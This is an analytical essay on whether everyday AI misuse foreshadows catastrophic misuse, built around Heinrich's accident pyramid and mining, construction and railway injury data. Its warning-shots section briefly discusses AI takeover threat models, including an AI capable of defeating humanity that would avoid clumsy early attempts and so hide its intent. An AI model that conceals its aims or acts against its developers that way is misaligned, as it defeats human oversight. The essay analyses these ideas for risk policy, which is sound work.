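# Does Frequent Minor AI Misuse Foreshadow Rare Catastrophic Misuse?

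## The accident pyramid and its use in thinking about AI misuse

The accident pyramid is a model from workplace safety that arranges accidents by severity, with many harmless events at the base, fewer minor injuries above them and one major injury at the top. Safety managers have used it for most of a century to argue that small accidents warn of large ones. A similar idea now appears in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). People use AI systems every day for spam, scams and low-grade hacking, while much AI safety policy concerns misuse that could kill many people or do billions of dollars of damage. The everyday cases are evidence about the rare ones if the pyramid is right about workplaces and also applies to AI, but both assumptions are open to doubt.

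### Heinrich's ratio and where it came from

In 1931 Herbert William Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at an American insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. People often confuse two well-known sets of figures from the book. To study causes, Heinrich took 12,000 closed claims at random from insurance files and 63,000 more cases from plant owners' records, and he concluded that unsafe acts by workers caused 88% of accidents. The pyramid comes from his separate estimate that in a group of 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury.

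He gave much less evidence for this second estimate. In the first three editions he mentioned only an "absorbing study", and in the fourth, published 28 years after the first, he gave its size as over 5,000 cases. Nobody can check the study, because its files are lost. The safety consultant Fred Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, reports that Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition, had to rely entirely on the earlier ones. Manuele doubts that the database ever existed. If the ratio came from 5,000 cases, more than 4,500 of them must have been accidents that hurt no one, and companies rarely opened a file on such accidents.

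The wording also changed between editions. A chart in the first edition describes all 330 accidents as having the same cause. The second edition instead calls them accidents of the same kind, and the third adds that they involve the same person. Heinrich explained none of these changes, though a ratio for one person repeating one mistake measures something different from a ratio across a whole industry. Manuele's counterexample is a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth storey. Heinrich's figures would give that worker a 10 in 11 chance of escaping injury.

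Heinrich counted an injury as "major" if someone reported it to an insurance carrier or to the state compensation commissioner, and as "minor" if it was a scratch or bruise of the sort that needs first aid. He added that most major injuries were not deaths, fractures or dismemberments, so his ratio did not compare trivial accidents with deaths. Many readers have missed this. Manuele describes a safety director whose company had one death and 30 injuries with days off work in a single year, and who took this as proof of the 1-to-29 ratio. By Heinrich's definitions, all 31 cases were major.

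Frank Bird revised the figures in the late 1960s, using 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies. His version has 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses (events that could have hurt someone but did not) for each serious injury. Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, calls this the most widely recognised pyramid in current use, and notes that Bird's research, like Heinrich's, is unavailable for review. A 1972 study of 50 plants in one multinational company found a ratio of 1 to 19 to 175. The number of minor injuries for each major one was therefore 29 in Heinrich's figures, 10 in Bird's and 19 in the 1972 study, though some of that spread may come from differences in what each counted as minor. Paul Difford partly defends Heinrich, replying to Manuele that no evidence shows Heinrich to have been wrong, but he rejects the idea that cutting minor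 injuries cuts major ones in proportion.

### Two claims in one picture

The pyramid runs together two claims that can be true or false separately.

The stable-ratio claim is that minor and major events occur in a roughly fixed proportion, so one can estimate the number of major events from the number of minor ones. If every accident has the same chance *p* of causing a major injury, *N* accidents produce about *p* × *N* major injuries. With Heinrich's *p* of 1/330, a factory with 3,300 accidents a year should expect about ten. This is reasonable if luck decides severity. A wrench dropped from a scaffold may land on the ground, on somebody's boot or on somebody's head, and over thousands of dropped wrenches the proportions should stabilize. The estimate fails if *p* differs between kinds of accident, or if people stop reporting the small ones.

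The common-cause claim is that minor and major events arise from the same causes, so that removing the causes of one reduces the other. Heinrich held that the main causes of harmless accidents are, on average, identical with those of major injuries. The claim is appealing because the same worn ladder can cause a stumble or a broken neck, and each stumble is a chance to discover that the ladder is worn. Bird and his co-author George Germain concluded that a company that reports, investigates and prevents its near misses will reduce accidents at every level of the pyramid, including the most serious.

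The claims of a steady ratio and of shared causes can each hold without the other. In a growing city, bicycle thefts and murders may rise together for years in a steady proportion because both grow with exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could occur (here, the number of people living there), but better bicycle locks would not prevent murders. Icy roads cause both scraped bumpers and fatal crashes, and gritting the roads reduces both, yet the proportion between them may change with every storm. Statisticians have since tested the ratio on workplace deaths, and other researchers have studied whether the causes are shared.

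### Three things "foreshadow" can mean

Saying that small events foreshadow large ones can mean that the number of small events predicts the number of large ones. For example, a town engineer might count minor collisions at a junction to estimate how many people will die there next year.

The pyramid can also mean that reducing small events reduces large ones. A care home relies on this idea when it fixes loose carpets because residents keep stumbling, in the hope of fewer broken hips. It doesn't need to estimate how many hips will break.

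It can also mean that a particular small event warns of a particular large one. For example, a shopkeeper might find fresh scratches around the lock on Monday and expect a burglary by the weekend. The scratches may be an excellent warning even if the number of scratched locks in the town each year doesn't help predict the number of burglaries.

Safety writing easily shifts between these three readings. Richard Fleming's *Too many incidents*, a column for the safety office of a US Air Force base, notes within a few lines that the base averages about one incident a day, cites Heinrich's ratio, and presents near misses as warning signs of hazards and unsafe behaviour. With AI, the readings lead to different actions. Governments using minor misuse as a forecast would count AI scams to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. AI companies using it as a lever would ban scammers partly to prevent one.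 Companies treating it as a warning would watch a particular user whose requests look like preparation for catastrophic misuse.

### Minor and catastrophic misuse

Minor misuse is deliberate harmful use of AI that does limited damage per event, such as spam, ordinary scams and commodity phishing (mass-produced messages that trick people into giving up passwords). The limit applies to each event, so a million small frauds all count as minor even if their combined losses are enormous. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit catalogue of press reports. In 2023, people on the forum 4chan used a commercial voice generator to make hateful and violent imitations of celebrities' voices. Criminals have used ChatGPT to write malware.

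Catastrophic misuse is deliberate harmful use of AI that contributes to mass deaths or to damage in the billions of dollars. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets a similar threshold for an AI catastrophe, requiring deaths, injuries or property destruction that at least match those of a major natural disaster. Policymakers most often discuss a biological attack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned of one with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A cyberattack that cut off power or water to a whole region for weeks could also qualify. Some misuse is much more serious than petty crime but falls well short of catastrophe. For example, *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a breach of nine Mexican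 government agencies in which attackers used AI coding agents and took large amounts of private data.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm, from accidents, in which nobody realised that harm would follow, and from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. Hoffmann similarly distinguishes intentional from unintentional harm, but warns that real intentions lie on a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness between the two.

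Heinrich's pyramid counts accidents. A worker who drops a wrench from a scaffold doesn't mean to, and chance largely determines whether it kills anyone. A scammer who empties a bank account has done what he meant to do, so there is no probability *p* that the same crime would have turned out to be a mass killing. If minor and catastrophic misuse are connected, it must be through something else, such as the same weak safeguards, the same tools, or people who move from one to the other.

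### The inference as people make it about AI

People make this inference about AI in several forms, the crudest of which is counting incidents. TechRadar's *'The world is in peril'*, a 2026 list of reasons to fear an AI apocalypse, includes the 108 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between November 2025 and January 2026. The article concedes that many may be minor, but says every report of fraud or dangerous advice "adds up". It also concedes that better tracking may explain part of the increase, and that more AI tools in more places will produce more problems. Those concessions are most of the case against the inference. The database also mixes misuse with malfunctions, and Hoffmann cautions that it over-represents attention-grabbing incidents because it depends on journalists.

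A more careful version counts only events that lie on the way to a disaster, so it would exclude spam. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes reporting rules for AI modelled on those for nuclear power. The American nuclear regulator requires reports of many precursors to large-scale harm, even when no harm came close. A precursor is an earlier step towards a particular event, or the failure of a barrier that should have stopped it. Laboratory rules similarly treat the escape of an organism from containment as an incident whether or not anyone falls ill.

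Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson (2026) apply the idea to weapons in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*. They criticize AI companies for concentrating on pandemics and neglecting chemical and explosive attacks, and add that someone exploring one of those with AI today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". But they also say that the technical steps for chemical weapons and for viruses are entirely different, which limits how much such a rehearsal could help. The rest of the work could carry over, especially getting around export controls and hiding one's tracks, which they say AI can also help with.

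Amodei made another kind of argument in June 2026, when he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks of Mythos-class models, a line of powerful systems from his own company. His evidence is what the models can do, so the argument would hold even if nobody had yet misused one.

### Warning shots

The closest thing to the pyramid in writing about AI is the idea of a warning shot, a disaster bad enough to frighten people but small enough that they can still respond. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build human-level AI, calls such a "Chernobyl moment" a common prediction. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a 2025 post critical of the usual reasoning, describes it as follows. Weak models will try and fail many times before a capable one exists, and where many people can each act alone, the one with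 the worst judgement tends to act first. The uneven abilities of current systems lend this some support, since a model that is excellent at one stage of a plan and poor at the next may well fail in public. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, expects enough of these events that it has built a framework for tracking them and reporting them to policymakers. IST's *Q&A* (2026) describes the framework, which covers loss of control over AI rather than misuse.

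Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doubt that any clear warning will come. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make clumsy attempts first. They also do not expect harm to grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being hominids did not get a tenth of the way to the moon. *Warning shots*, an August 2026 post in the newsletter The Real AI, argues that a single AI incident could kill everyone, with no guarantee of a smaller one beforehand. It also argues that governments can act without a warning, as they did on nuclear weapons, whose power they understood before seeing a detonation.

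Much of the dispute is about whether anyone would respond to a warning shot. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the losses from a disaster fall equally on the company that leads the race and the one that follows. They therefore don't affect the decision to deploy first, and a warning shot changes little unless it leads to new liability rules. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* examines whether particular disasters would be sudden, surprising and traceable to AI. A pandemic might never be traced to its source, since the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza are still unresolved. People get used to cyberattacks as the attacks slowly become more frequent and severe. If that is right, a steady run of minor misuse could make the public less alert to a serious attack.

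This debate can settle only so much about misuse, for two reasons. First, the "small" disaster in it is often enormous. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a warning shot from which people draw the wrong lesson is a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon that decimates the population, which is already catastrophic misuse. They are asking about the step from catastrophe to extinction, several levels above the step from scams to catastrophe. Second, their main argument depends on a single adversary clever enough to wait. Human misusers are numerous and vary widely in skill, so some will probably bungle an attempt before someone else succeeds.

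In the essay that Axios quotes, Amodei bets against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. He expects the danger to build up across millions of people over a few years. On that reasoning, the risk depends on how many people could carry out an attack and on the small chance that any one of them tries. The number of AI scams is informative only to the extent that it tracks one of those quantities.

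## Whether minor accidents predict deaths in workplace data

Governments have counted workplace deaths and lesser injuries for decades, so the claim that the two occur in a stable ratio can be tested directly. The ratio varies widely between settings, and much of the apparent link between minor accidents and deaths arises because larger workplaces have more of both.

### How much the ratio varies

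In mid-1990s Britain, for every death at work there were 207 major injuries, 1,402 injuries that kept someone off work for more than three days, and 2,754 minor injuries. These figures come from *The cost to Britain of workplace accidents and work-related ill health* (1999), a study by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator.

A 1991 study of confined spaces such as tanks, sewers and pits found only about 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Small mistakes are far more dangerous there than elsewhere, according to *Confined Spaces* (2011), an entry in the International Labour Organization's safety encyclopaedia. About two-thirds of the accidents involved a hazardous atmosphere, and in roughly 70% of those the air was already dangerous before anyone went in. A worker who climbs into a tank without oxygen can die without having had a minor injury first,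 and would-be rescuers sometimes die as well.

Some of the gap may come from where each study drew the line between minor and serious. The British figures give 20 minor injuries for each serious injury or death if absences of more than three days count as minor, but only 1.7 if they count as serious, which is not far from the confined-space ratio. According to the encyclopaedia entry, the only confined-space data available came from the United States and covered only fatal accidents. A worker who feels dizzy in a sewer and climbs out probably doesn't report it, so the true number of minor events could be much higher.

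Even with perfect records, the ratio of minor injuries to deaths for a whole economy would be an average over very different kinds of work, so it would change whenever the mix of work changed. Suppose a firm has 1,000 minor injuries a year in its warehouses, where there is one death for every 1,000 minor injuries, and 10 in tank cleaning, where there is one death for every 10. It should expect two deaths a year. If it doubles its tank cleaning, its total number of minor injuries rises by only about 1%, but its expected deaths rise by half.

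### Small accidents and deaths in American mines

A mine manager needs to know whether a mine with many small accidents this year is more likely than other mines to have a death next year. A national ratio, even a stable one, would be of little help with that. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) studied this question using records from 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Yorio and Moore both worked at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's workplace safety research institute.

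American mines report accidents to a federal regulator under a fixed identity number, so Yorio and Moore could follow each mine from year to year. Nearly half of the mines produced sand and gravel, about a quarter stone and a fifth coal. The lesser events fell into four groups: injuries that disabled someone permanently, injuries that led to missed days of work or normal duty, injuries that needed medical treatment but led to no missed days, and near misses. Mines had to report an event without injuries only if it was serious, such as a roof fall, an explosion, a lasting fire or a failed hoist. About three-quarters of the 22,140 near misses on file were falls of the roof or the working face.

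Yorio and Moore then tested whether the number of events of each kind in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. Their results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a mine with a 1 in 200 chance of a death has odds of 1 to 199. An odds ratio of 2 means that each extra event in the previous year doubles those odds. In symbols, if *p* is the chance of a death this year, the model is

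log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × (events last year)

and the odds ratio is *e* raised to the power *b*. For a mine that starts at 1 in 200, or 0.5%, an odds ratio of 6.63 raises the chance to about 3.2%, and one of 1.08 raises it to 0.54%.

| Event in the previous year | Odds ratio, each kind on its own | Odds ratio, allowing for hours worked and the other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
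| Injury costing days of work or normal duty | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury needing treatment only | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Each kind of event, considered alone, was associated with a higher chance of a death the next year. But mines where people work more hours have more accidents of every kind, including fatal ones. When Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and the other three kinds of event, the figure for a disabling injury fell from 6.63 to 1.37 (plausible range 1.05 to 1.82), and the figure for a near miss fell from 1.08 to 1.02. The links for the two kinds of ordinary injury were no longer statistically significant, meaning chance alone could easily have produced links as strong as those that remained.

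Exposure, here the number of hours worked, is a confounder. It raises the counts of both minor accidents and deaths, which links them even if neither affects the other. In the year before a death, mines had 5.48 lost-time injuries on average, against 0.53 at other mines, a tenfold difference. Per 200,000 hours worked, the figures were 3.62 and 1.70, only about double. The gap in near misses remained much larger after the same adjustment, falling from about fifteenfold to about sevenfold. Hours worked also strongly predicted deaths, with Yorio and Moore's estimate implying that doubling the hours raises the odds of a fatal year by about 70%.

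The adjusted figures may not be the right ones to use. Yorio and Moore worried that adjusting for a mine's size could hide a real effect, because size also drives minor accidents. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020), which restates the results for the mining industry, treats the raw and adjusted figures as upper and lower bounds. On that view, an ordinary injury raises the chance of a death by somewhere between nothing and 19%. The raw counts are enough for predicting which mines are likely to have a death, though a list of the biggest mines would be useful for much of the same purpose. To find out whether preventing injuries would prevent deaths, we need the adjusted figures, because preventing a sprained wrist doesn't change how many hours a mine operates.

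### Whether the mining results form a pyramid

If the pyramid held in mining, the odds ratio should fall steadily from the most serious kind of event to the least. It almost does, with disabling injuries highest and near misses lowest, but injuries that needed only treatment predicted a later death more strongly than the more serious injuries that caused lost workdays.

Both papers estimate that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one disabling injury. This looks like a mistake. Odds ratios multiply, so the equivalent number of near misses is the power to which 1.08 must be raised to reach 6.63, which is about 25. With the adjusted figures it is about 16, so the estimate depends on whether the analyst allows for hours worked, even within one data set.

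Yorio and Moore found a clearer pyramid when they grouped mines by the total number of working days lost to injuries. Compared with mines that lost no days, mines that lost more than 100 had 17.34 times the odds of a death the next year, or 2.69 times after adjusting for hours worked. Mines that lost 17 to 100 days had 6.30 times the odds, or 1.75 times after adjustment. Mines that lost 1 to 16 days were no worse than mines that lost none after adjustment. However, Yorio and Moore tried a variety of groupings and kept the ones within which the effect was stable. That is a reasonable way to explore data, but nobody knows whether the same cut-offs would work on other mines. Even the adjusted odds ratio of 2.69 would raise a 0.5% chance of a death to only about 1.3%, so nearly all the mines classed as dangerous would have no deaths the next year.

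Yorio and Moore conclude that there is no "hard and fast ratio" between minor events and deaths, but that a mine which reduces its minor events should expect deaths to fall by some unknown proportion. The evidence supports the lack of a fixed ratio well, but it doesn't show that reducing minor events would reduce deaths, because the study only observed mines. A mine with few accidents may have better managers, newer equipment or softer rock, and a neighbouring mine wouldn't gain these by cutting its accident count.

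The adjustment for hours worked also doesn't account for the type of mine, which affects the hazards workers are exposed to. Most of the near misses were roof falls, which can happen in an underground coal mine but not in an open sand and gravel pit. Part of the link between near misses and deaths could therefore come from the difference between working underground and working in the open.

The effect also depends on the time scale. Yorio and Moore found it with a gap of one year between the small events and the death, but when they tried predicting from month to month, it disappeared for every kind of event. They attribute this to the number of months with no events at all, which is probably right. Still, the study doesn't support a manager who sees a bad month and expects a death in the next.

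Finally, Yorio and Moore recorded only whether each mine had any deaths in a given year, so that one disaster wouldn't dominate the results. This reduced 772 deaths to 668 fatal years. The 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine, which killed 29 people, counted the same as a single death from a fall. The study therefore estimates the chance that a mine has any deaths in a year. It doesn't account for how many people die, which is most of what matters to someone worried about mass-casualty events.

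### The result in later years

NIOSH researchers repeated the analysis for a later, overlapping period in *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), which covered 24,910 mines and 413 fatal events from 2006 to 2017 and adjusted for hours worked throughout. This time disabling injuries didn't significantly predict a death. Their odds ratio was 1.13, with a range from 0.83 to 1.54, so the true effect could be zero or slightly protective. Ordinary injuries, which had dropped out of the earlier analysis, now predicted deaths, with odds ratios of 1.02 for those that led to lost days and 1.04 for those that didn't. The odds ratio for near misses was 1.03.

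The change is partly due to method, since the earlier adjusted model included all four kinds of event at once and the later one took them one at a time. But a predictor that predicts deaths in one period and not in another that shares seven of its years is too unreliable to plan around. Only near misses were significant in both analyses. Yorio and colleagues also got equivalent results when they counted every death instead of coding years as fatal or not. That answers part of the worry about coding, but one data set with a single disaster on the scale of Upper Big Branch provides little evidence about disasters.

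Yorio and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether a death predicted minor events. In the year after a death, reported near misses rose by 67%, while injuries didn't rise significantly. The most likely explanation, which they favour, is that people are much more willing to report near misses after a death. If so, near-miss counts partly measure how carefully people are looking.

This may help explain why researchers in other industries have found the opposite relationship. Yorio and colleagues cite work on commercial aviation in which more reported incidents went with fewer deaths, and a comparison of American states in which those with low nonfatal injury rates tended to have high death rates. They also cite construction research in which efforts to push an already low injury count towards zero made a death more likely. If managers reward low numbers, workers learn not to report small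 accidents, and the hazards that caused them remain, so a low count can reflect fear of reporting as well as safety.

### The construction firms

Construction companies usually judge safety by the recordable injury rate (TRIR), the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, or about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Clients use the rate to choose contractors, and companies use it to evaluate managers. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020), a collaboration between academics and executives, examined whether the rate is reliable enough for these uses.

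Researchers collected 15 years of monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction firms. For each firm, they fitted several statistical models to past injury rates, kept the best one and tested it on rates left out of the fitting. The best model was right in only 2 to 4% of trials, so they concluded that the injury rate is 96 to 98% random. They needed at least 100 months of data before past rates predicted future rates reasonably well. They also found no association between the injury rate and deaths, and inferred that the two happen for different reasons.

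Hallowell and colleagues describe the 96 to 98% figure both as the share of trials in which the model failed and as the share of variation that is due to chance. The first doesn't imply the second, because a model can also fail when it lacks relevant information. A model that included what each firm was building, or how many new workers it had taken on, might have done better than one that used only the firm's past rate.

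Their argument about small numbers is much stronger, and anyone can check it. Suppose a firm has one recordable injury in 200,000 hours, which makes its rate 1.0. Its underlying rate is the one it would show over a very long time if its safety practices stayed the same. For rare events, the 95% confidence interval that Hallowell and colleagues use for this underlying rate is approximately

*x* + *z*²/2 ± *z* × √(*x* + *z*²/4)

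where *x* is the number of injuries and *z* is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. With one injury, the middle of the interval is 1 + 1.92 = 2.92. The margin is 1.96 × √1.96, or 2.74. The interval therefore runs from 0.18 to 5.66, and the top is about thirty times the bottom. If the firm has two injuries in its next 200,000 hours, the new interval is 0.55 to 7.29, which overlaps most of the old one. The manager has twice as many injuries to explain and no good reason to think that the site has become more dangerous. To pin down a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way, a firm would need about 300 million hours of work.

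### Problems with the construction study

The stated size of the data set can't be right. Hallowell and colleagues report 3.26 trillion hours across ten firms and 15 years, which is about 21.7 billion hours per firm per year, or roughly 11 million full-time workers at each firm. The whole American construction industry employs fewer people than that. If "trillion" is a slip for "billion", the average firm had about 11,000 workers, which is believable. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, repeat the figure of more than 3 trillion hours. The original report also gives 17 years of data in its key findings but 15 in the main text.

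The interval arithmetic still holds because it doesn't depend on the size of the data set. The claim about deaths is more doubtful. Hallowell and colleagues give no count of deaths, no estimate of the size of the association and no margin of error. For the details of their method, they refer readers to a doctoral thesis by one of the team, Rico Salas. If the true total was 3.26 billion hours, and about ten in every 100,000 full-time workers died each year, roughly the American average for construction, the ten firms would have had around 160 deaths. Those deaths would be spread over 1,800 monthly reports, so most reports would contain none. If each extra injury raised the odds of a death by 2%, as each near miss did in the mines, data like these could easily fail to show it.

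Hallowell and colleagues argue that a firm's injury rate over a few months is mostly noise. If so, it is a poor measure of how dangerous the firm is, and it will show little association with deaths even when danger causes both. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell note that death rates are even less stable than injury rates, because deaths are rarer. With noise in both rates, we should expect to find no association even if a weak link exists. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that a construction firm can't use its recent injury rate to tell whether a death is coming. Hallowell and colleagues invited other researchers to challenge their assumptions and run independent tests.

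The construction study and the mining studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yorio and Moore found that ordinary injuries added almost nothing to the prediction of a death after accounting for hours worked and other kinds of events. Their month-by-month analysis found no predictive value, and the construction data were also monthly. The events that kept some predictive value in both mining periods were near misses, mostly roof falls that could have killed someone. The recordable injury rate includes injuries as minor as a cut finger that needs stitches, but it excludes near misses such as a steel beam landing beside a worker.

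Oguz Erkal and Hallowell propose replacing the injury rate with the share of dangerous hazards that have adequate safeguards. An observer lists every hazard on a site with more than 1,500 joules of energy, the level above which contact is most likely to cause a serious injury or death, and records how many have a safeguard that works even if someone makes a mistake. In their example, a crew uses a crane to lift a shelter over a pipe, near power lines and traffic. Five of the nine such hazards have adequate safeguards, so the score is 56%. Unlike an injury count, this measure covers only hazards that can kill, and it accounts for exposure because its denominator is the number of those hazards present.

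### Exposure in counts of AI misuse

An AI company's count of banned scammers, like a mine's raw count of injuries, can rise simply because there are more people. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts for fraud in a year when it has 100 million users, and 20,000 the next year, when it has 250 million. A newspaper could truthfully report that fraud bans had doubled, even though the rate had fallen from 100 to 80 per million users.

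The number of users is only a rough equivalent of hours worked. One person may send a message a month while another runs automated agents all day, so the number of requests or the amount of computing time would often be a better measure of exposure. The number of bans also depends on how hard the company looks for misuse. If it builds a better fraud detector, or hires more investigators after a scandal, bans will rise for the same reason that near-miss reports rose after a death in the mines. A low number of reported cases may therefore mean that users behave well or that nobody is checking.

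Growth in users still raises the total risk. If each user has the same tiny chance of attempting an attack, two and a half times as many users means two and a half times as many attempts. But the number of users would be enough to forecast that increase, just as hours worked provided much of the predictive power in the mining data. The number of scams adds information only if misuse per user changes and the cause of that change also makes severe misuse more or less likely.

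Choosing a denominator is harder for catastrophic misuse, because most users don't add to the risk, just as workers in a gravel pit aren't exposed to roof falls. The relevant exposure is the number of people who could get real help towards a mass-casualty attack from the model they use, which depends on the model's abilities and safeguards as well as its popularity. If a company signs up 50 million schoolchildren, its fraud rate per user will probably fall, but the few thousand users with the training to misuse its most capable model for a weapon will still have access to it.

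## Whether minor and major harms have the same causes

Accident counts can show whether minor injuries and deaths rise together, but not whether they have the same causes. Safety researchers call the idea of shared causes the common-cause hypothesis, and companies rely on it whenever they ask staff to report near misses. If it is right, a railway can learn from hundreds of harmless events what it would otherwise learn from a few fatal ones. Direct tests of the hypothesis are small and give it some support for accidents of the same type. It is much weaker for deliberate harm, because the person doing the harm also chooses how bad it will be.

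### Why a ratio is not evidence about causes

Wright's (2002) University of Strathclyde doctoral thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, separates what causes an accident from what makes it severe. How often trains hit cars at a level crossing depends on how often they arrive at the same time and how often something goes wrong, such as a driver trying to beat the train. How many people die depends on the train's speed and weight, the kind of vehicle and the number of passengers. If the railway ran faster trains over the crossing, the ratio of deaths to minor collisions would rise, though the causes of the collisions would be the same. A steady ratio wouldn't show that minor and fatal collisions have the same causes either, since growth in exposure alone can produce one.

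Heinrich offered some evidence that minor and major injuries have the same causes. For his first edition he sorted 50,000 accidents by cause and charted the results for major injuries, minor injuries and accidents without injury, and the three patterns looked very similar. But he allowed only one cause per accident, apparently chose them all himself, and dropped the chart from later editions without explanation. Petersen and Nestor Roos, who revised the book for its 1980 edition, argued that the causes differ. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity caused 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but hardly any of the lesser injuries.

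Wright rejects that argument too, because she thinks it confuses how often accidents of each severity happen with what causes them. Her objection is fair when the figures are used to test causes. A manager deciding where to spend a safety budget should still consider the figures, since better lifting technique won't prevent electrocutions.

She makes a similar objection to a Finnish study that critics have cited against the common-cause claim. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that deaths in manufacturing and construction did not follow the business cycle, though the death rate in construction rose after building activity fell. They concluded that fatal accidents have "their own distinctive logic and their own causes". However, their data covered only accident rates, working hours, unemployment, numbers of employees and cubic metres under construction. The data did not include the causes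 of individual accidents, and Saloniemi and Oksanen themselves called the material too limited to settle the matter. Their result counts against the expectation that deaths and minor accidents move together, but a slump could also change how severe accidents are, for instance by altering which jobs continue.

### Tests that compare causes

For her own test, Wright collected 240 incidents from one British railway company. Seventeen had killed or injured someone, 25 had caused damage and 198 were near misses. Her sources were formal inquiries, investigations of trains that had passed a red signal, and confidential staff reports. She assigned 750 codes to the incidents from a list of 21 factors in four groups: technical causes, immediate human lapses such as inattention, intermediate causes such as poor training, and remote causes such as bad procedures or company culture. Two experienced coders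 who worked separately on 14 of the incidents agreed on 78% of the codes.

The injury accidents averaged 4.6 codes each and the near misses 2.9. Formal inquiries are more thorough than staff reports, so Wright couldn't tell whether serious accidents really have more causes. She therefore compared proportions, checking for example whether inattention made up the same share of codes at each level of severity.

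None of the four broad groups differed significantly between injury accidents and near misses, but three of the 21 individual factors did. Poor training, poor procedures and knowledge-based errors (mistakes in reasoning through an unfamiliar problem) each made up a larger share of the codes in injury accidents. Wright called this qualified support for the common-cause claim.

The 18 matches out of 21 are weaker support for shared causes than they appear, because the 17 injury accidents produced only 78 codes. If a factor made up 10% of those codes and 5% of the 572 near-miss codes, the comparison would be about 8 codes against 29. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far a gap like this exceeds what chance would usually produce, would be about 3.4. Researchers normally require 3.84 for a single comparison of two groups, so the test would probably miss a factor that was twice as common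 among the injury codes.

Wright also set a stricter significance threshold than usual because she was making many comparisons. This is a standard precaution against false alarms, but the claim being tested here predicts no difference, so a stricter threshold makes the claim easier to support. At the ordinary 5% level, two of the four broad groups would also have differed significantly, as would rule-breaking. However, some of the differences may come from how the railway investigated, since an inquiry can examine training and procedures in detail, while a confidential report gives one person's account. The data fit anything from nearly identical causes to moderately different ones.

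Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, repeated the comparison for signals passed at danger on the Dutch railways and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. The common-cause claim should hold best for events like these, because when a driver looks away for a moment and passes a red signal, whether anybody dies depends on the track layout. At some signals, no other train can cross the driver's path, or catch points (a device that diverts a runaway train) will prevent a collision. The same lapse could be fatal at a signal without these protections.

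Aviation offers a less direct test. In *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020) examined 16 serious near misses from the files of the French air accident investigators. An AcciMap is a diagram of the factors behind an event, arranged in levels from equipment up to regulators and linked by arrows. They mapped the factors that contributed to each near miss and those that kept it from becoming a crash. The two sets of factors were similar in number and sat at similar levels, which they took as support for the common-cause claim. But the direction of the links between factors might still distinguish near misses from accidents. The sample contained only serious near misses, so the study can't show what an AcciMap of a crash would look like.

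Two other comparisons produced different results. Wright describes a Finnish study by Salminen and colleagues (1992) that compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious ones and found a different mix of causes. Organisational factors made up 11% of the causes in the fatal cases and 7% in the others, while work habits made up 11% and 17%. In blood transfusion, Kaplan, Battles and Mercer (1998) compared near misses with actual errors across 371 reports. The causes did not differ significantly among events that could have killed or injured a patient, but they did among trivial events. This would suggest that near misses are informative mainly when something serious could have happened, though Kaplan and colleagues used an extremely strict significance threshold, which again makes it easy to find no difference.

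The answer also depends on how broadly researchers define a cause. In *Construction accident causality*, Gibb, Lingard and colleagues found that a framework developed from 100 mostly minor British accidents was also useful for analysing 258 construction deaths in Australia and 27 American accidents of mixed severity. The framework includes supervision, design, site layout, risk management and the economic climate. Almost any accident has something wrong under one of those headings, and Gibb and colleagues did not try to compare how important each cause was. A loose cable and a collapsing trench can both be attributed to "poor supervision", but securing the cable would prevent only the first accident.

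### High-energy hazards

Manuele argues that many serious injuries are one-off events with complicated causes and few similar incidents on file. He points to American insurance claims from 1999 to 2003, when claims under $2,000 fell fastest. Claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much, and claims above $50,000 about a fifth as much. Workers may have become less willing to claim for small injuries, which would exaggerate the gap. But he allows that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when a source of high energy is present, such as moving vehicles or electricity.

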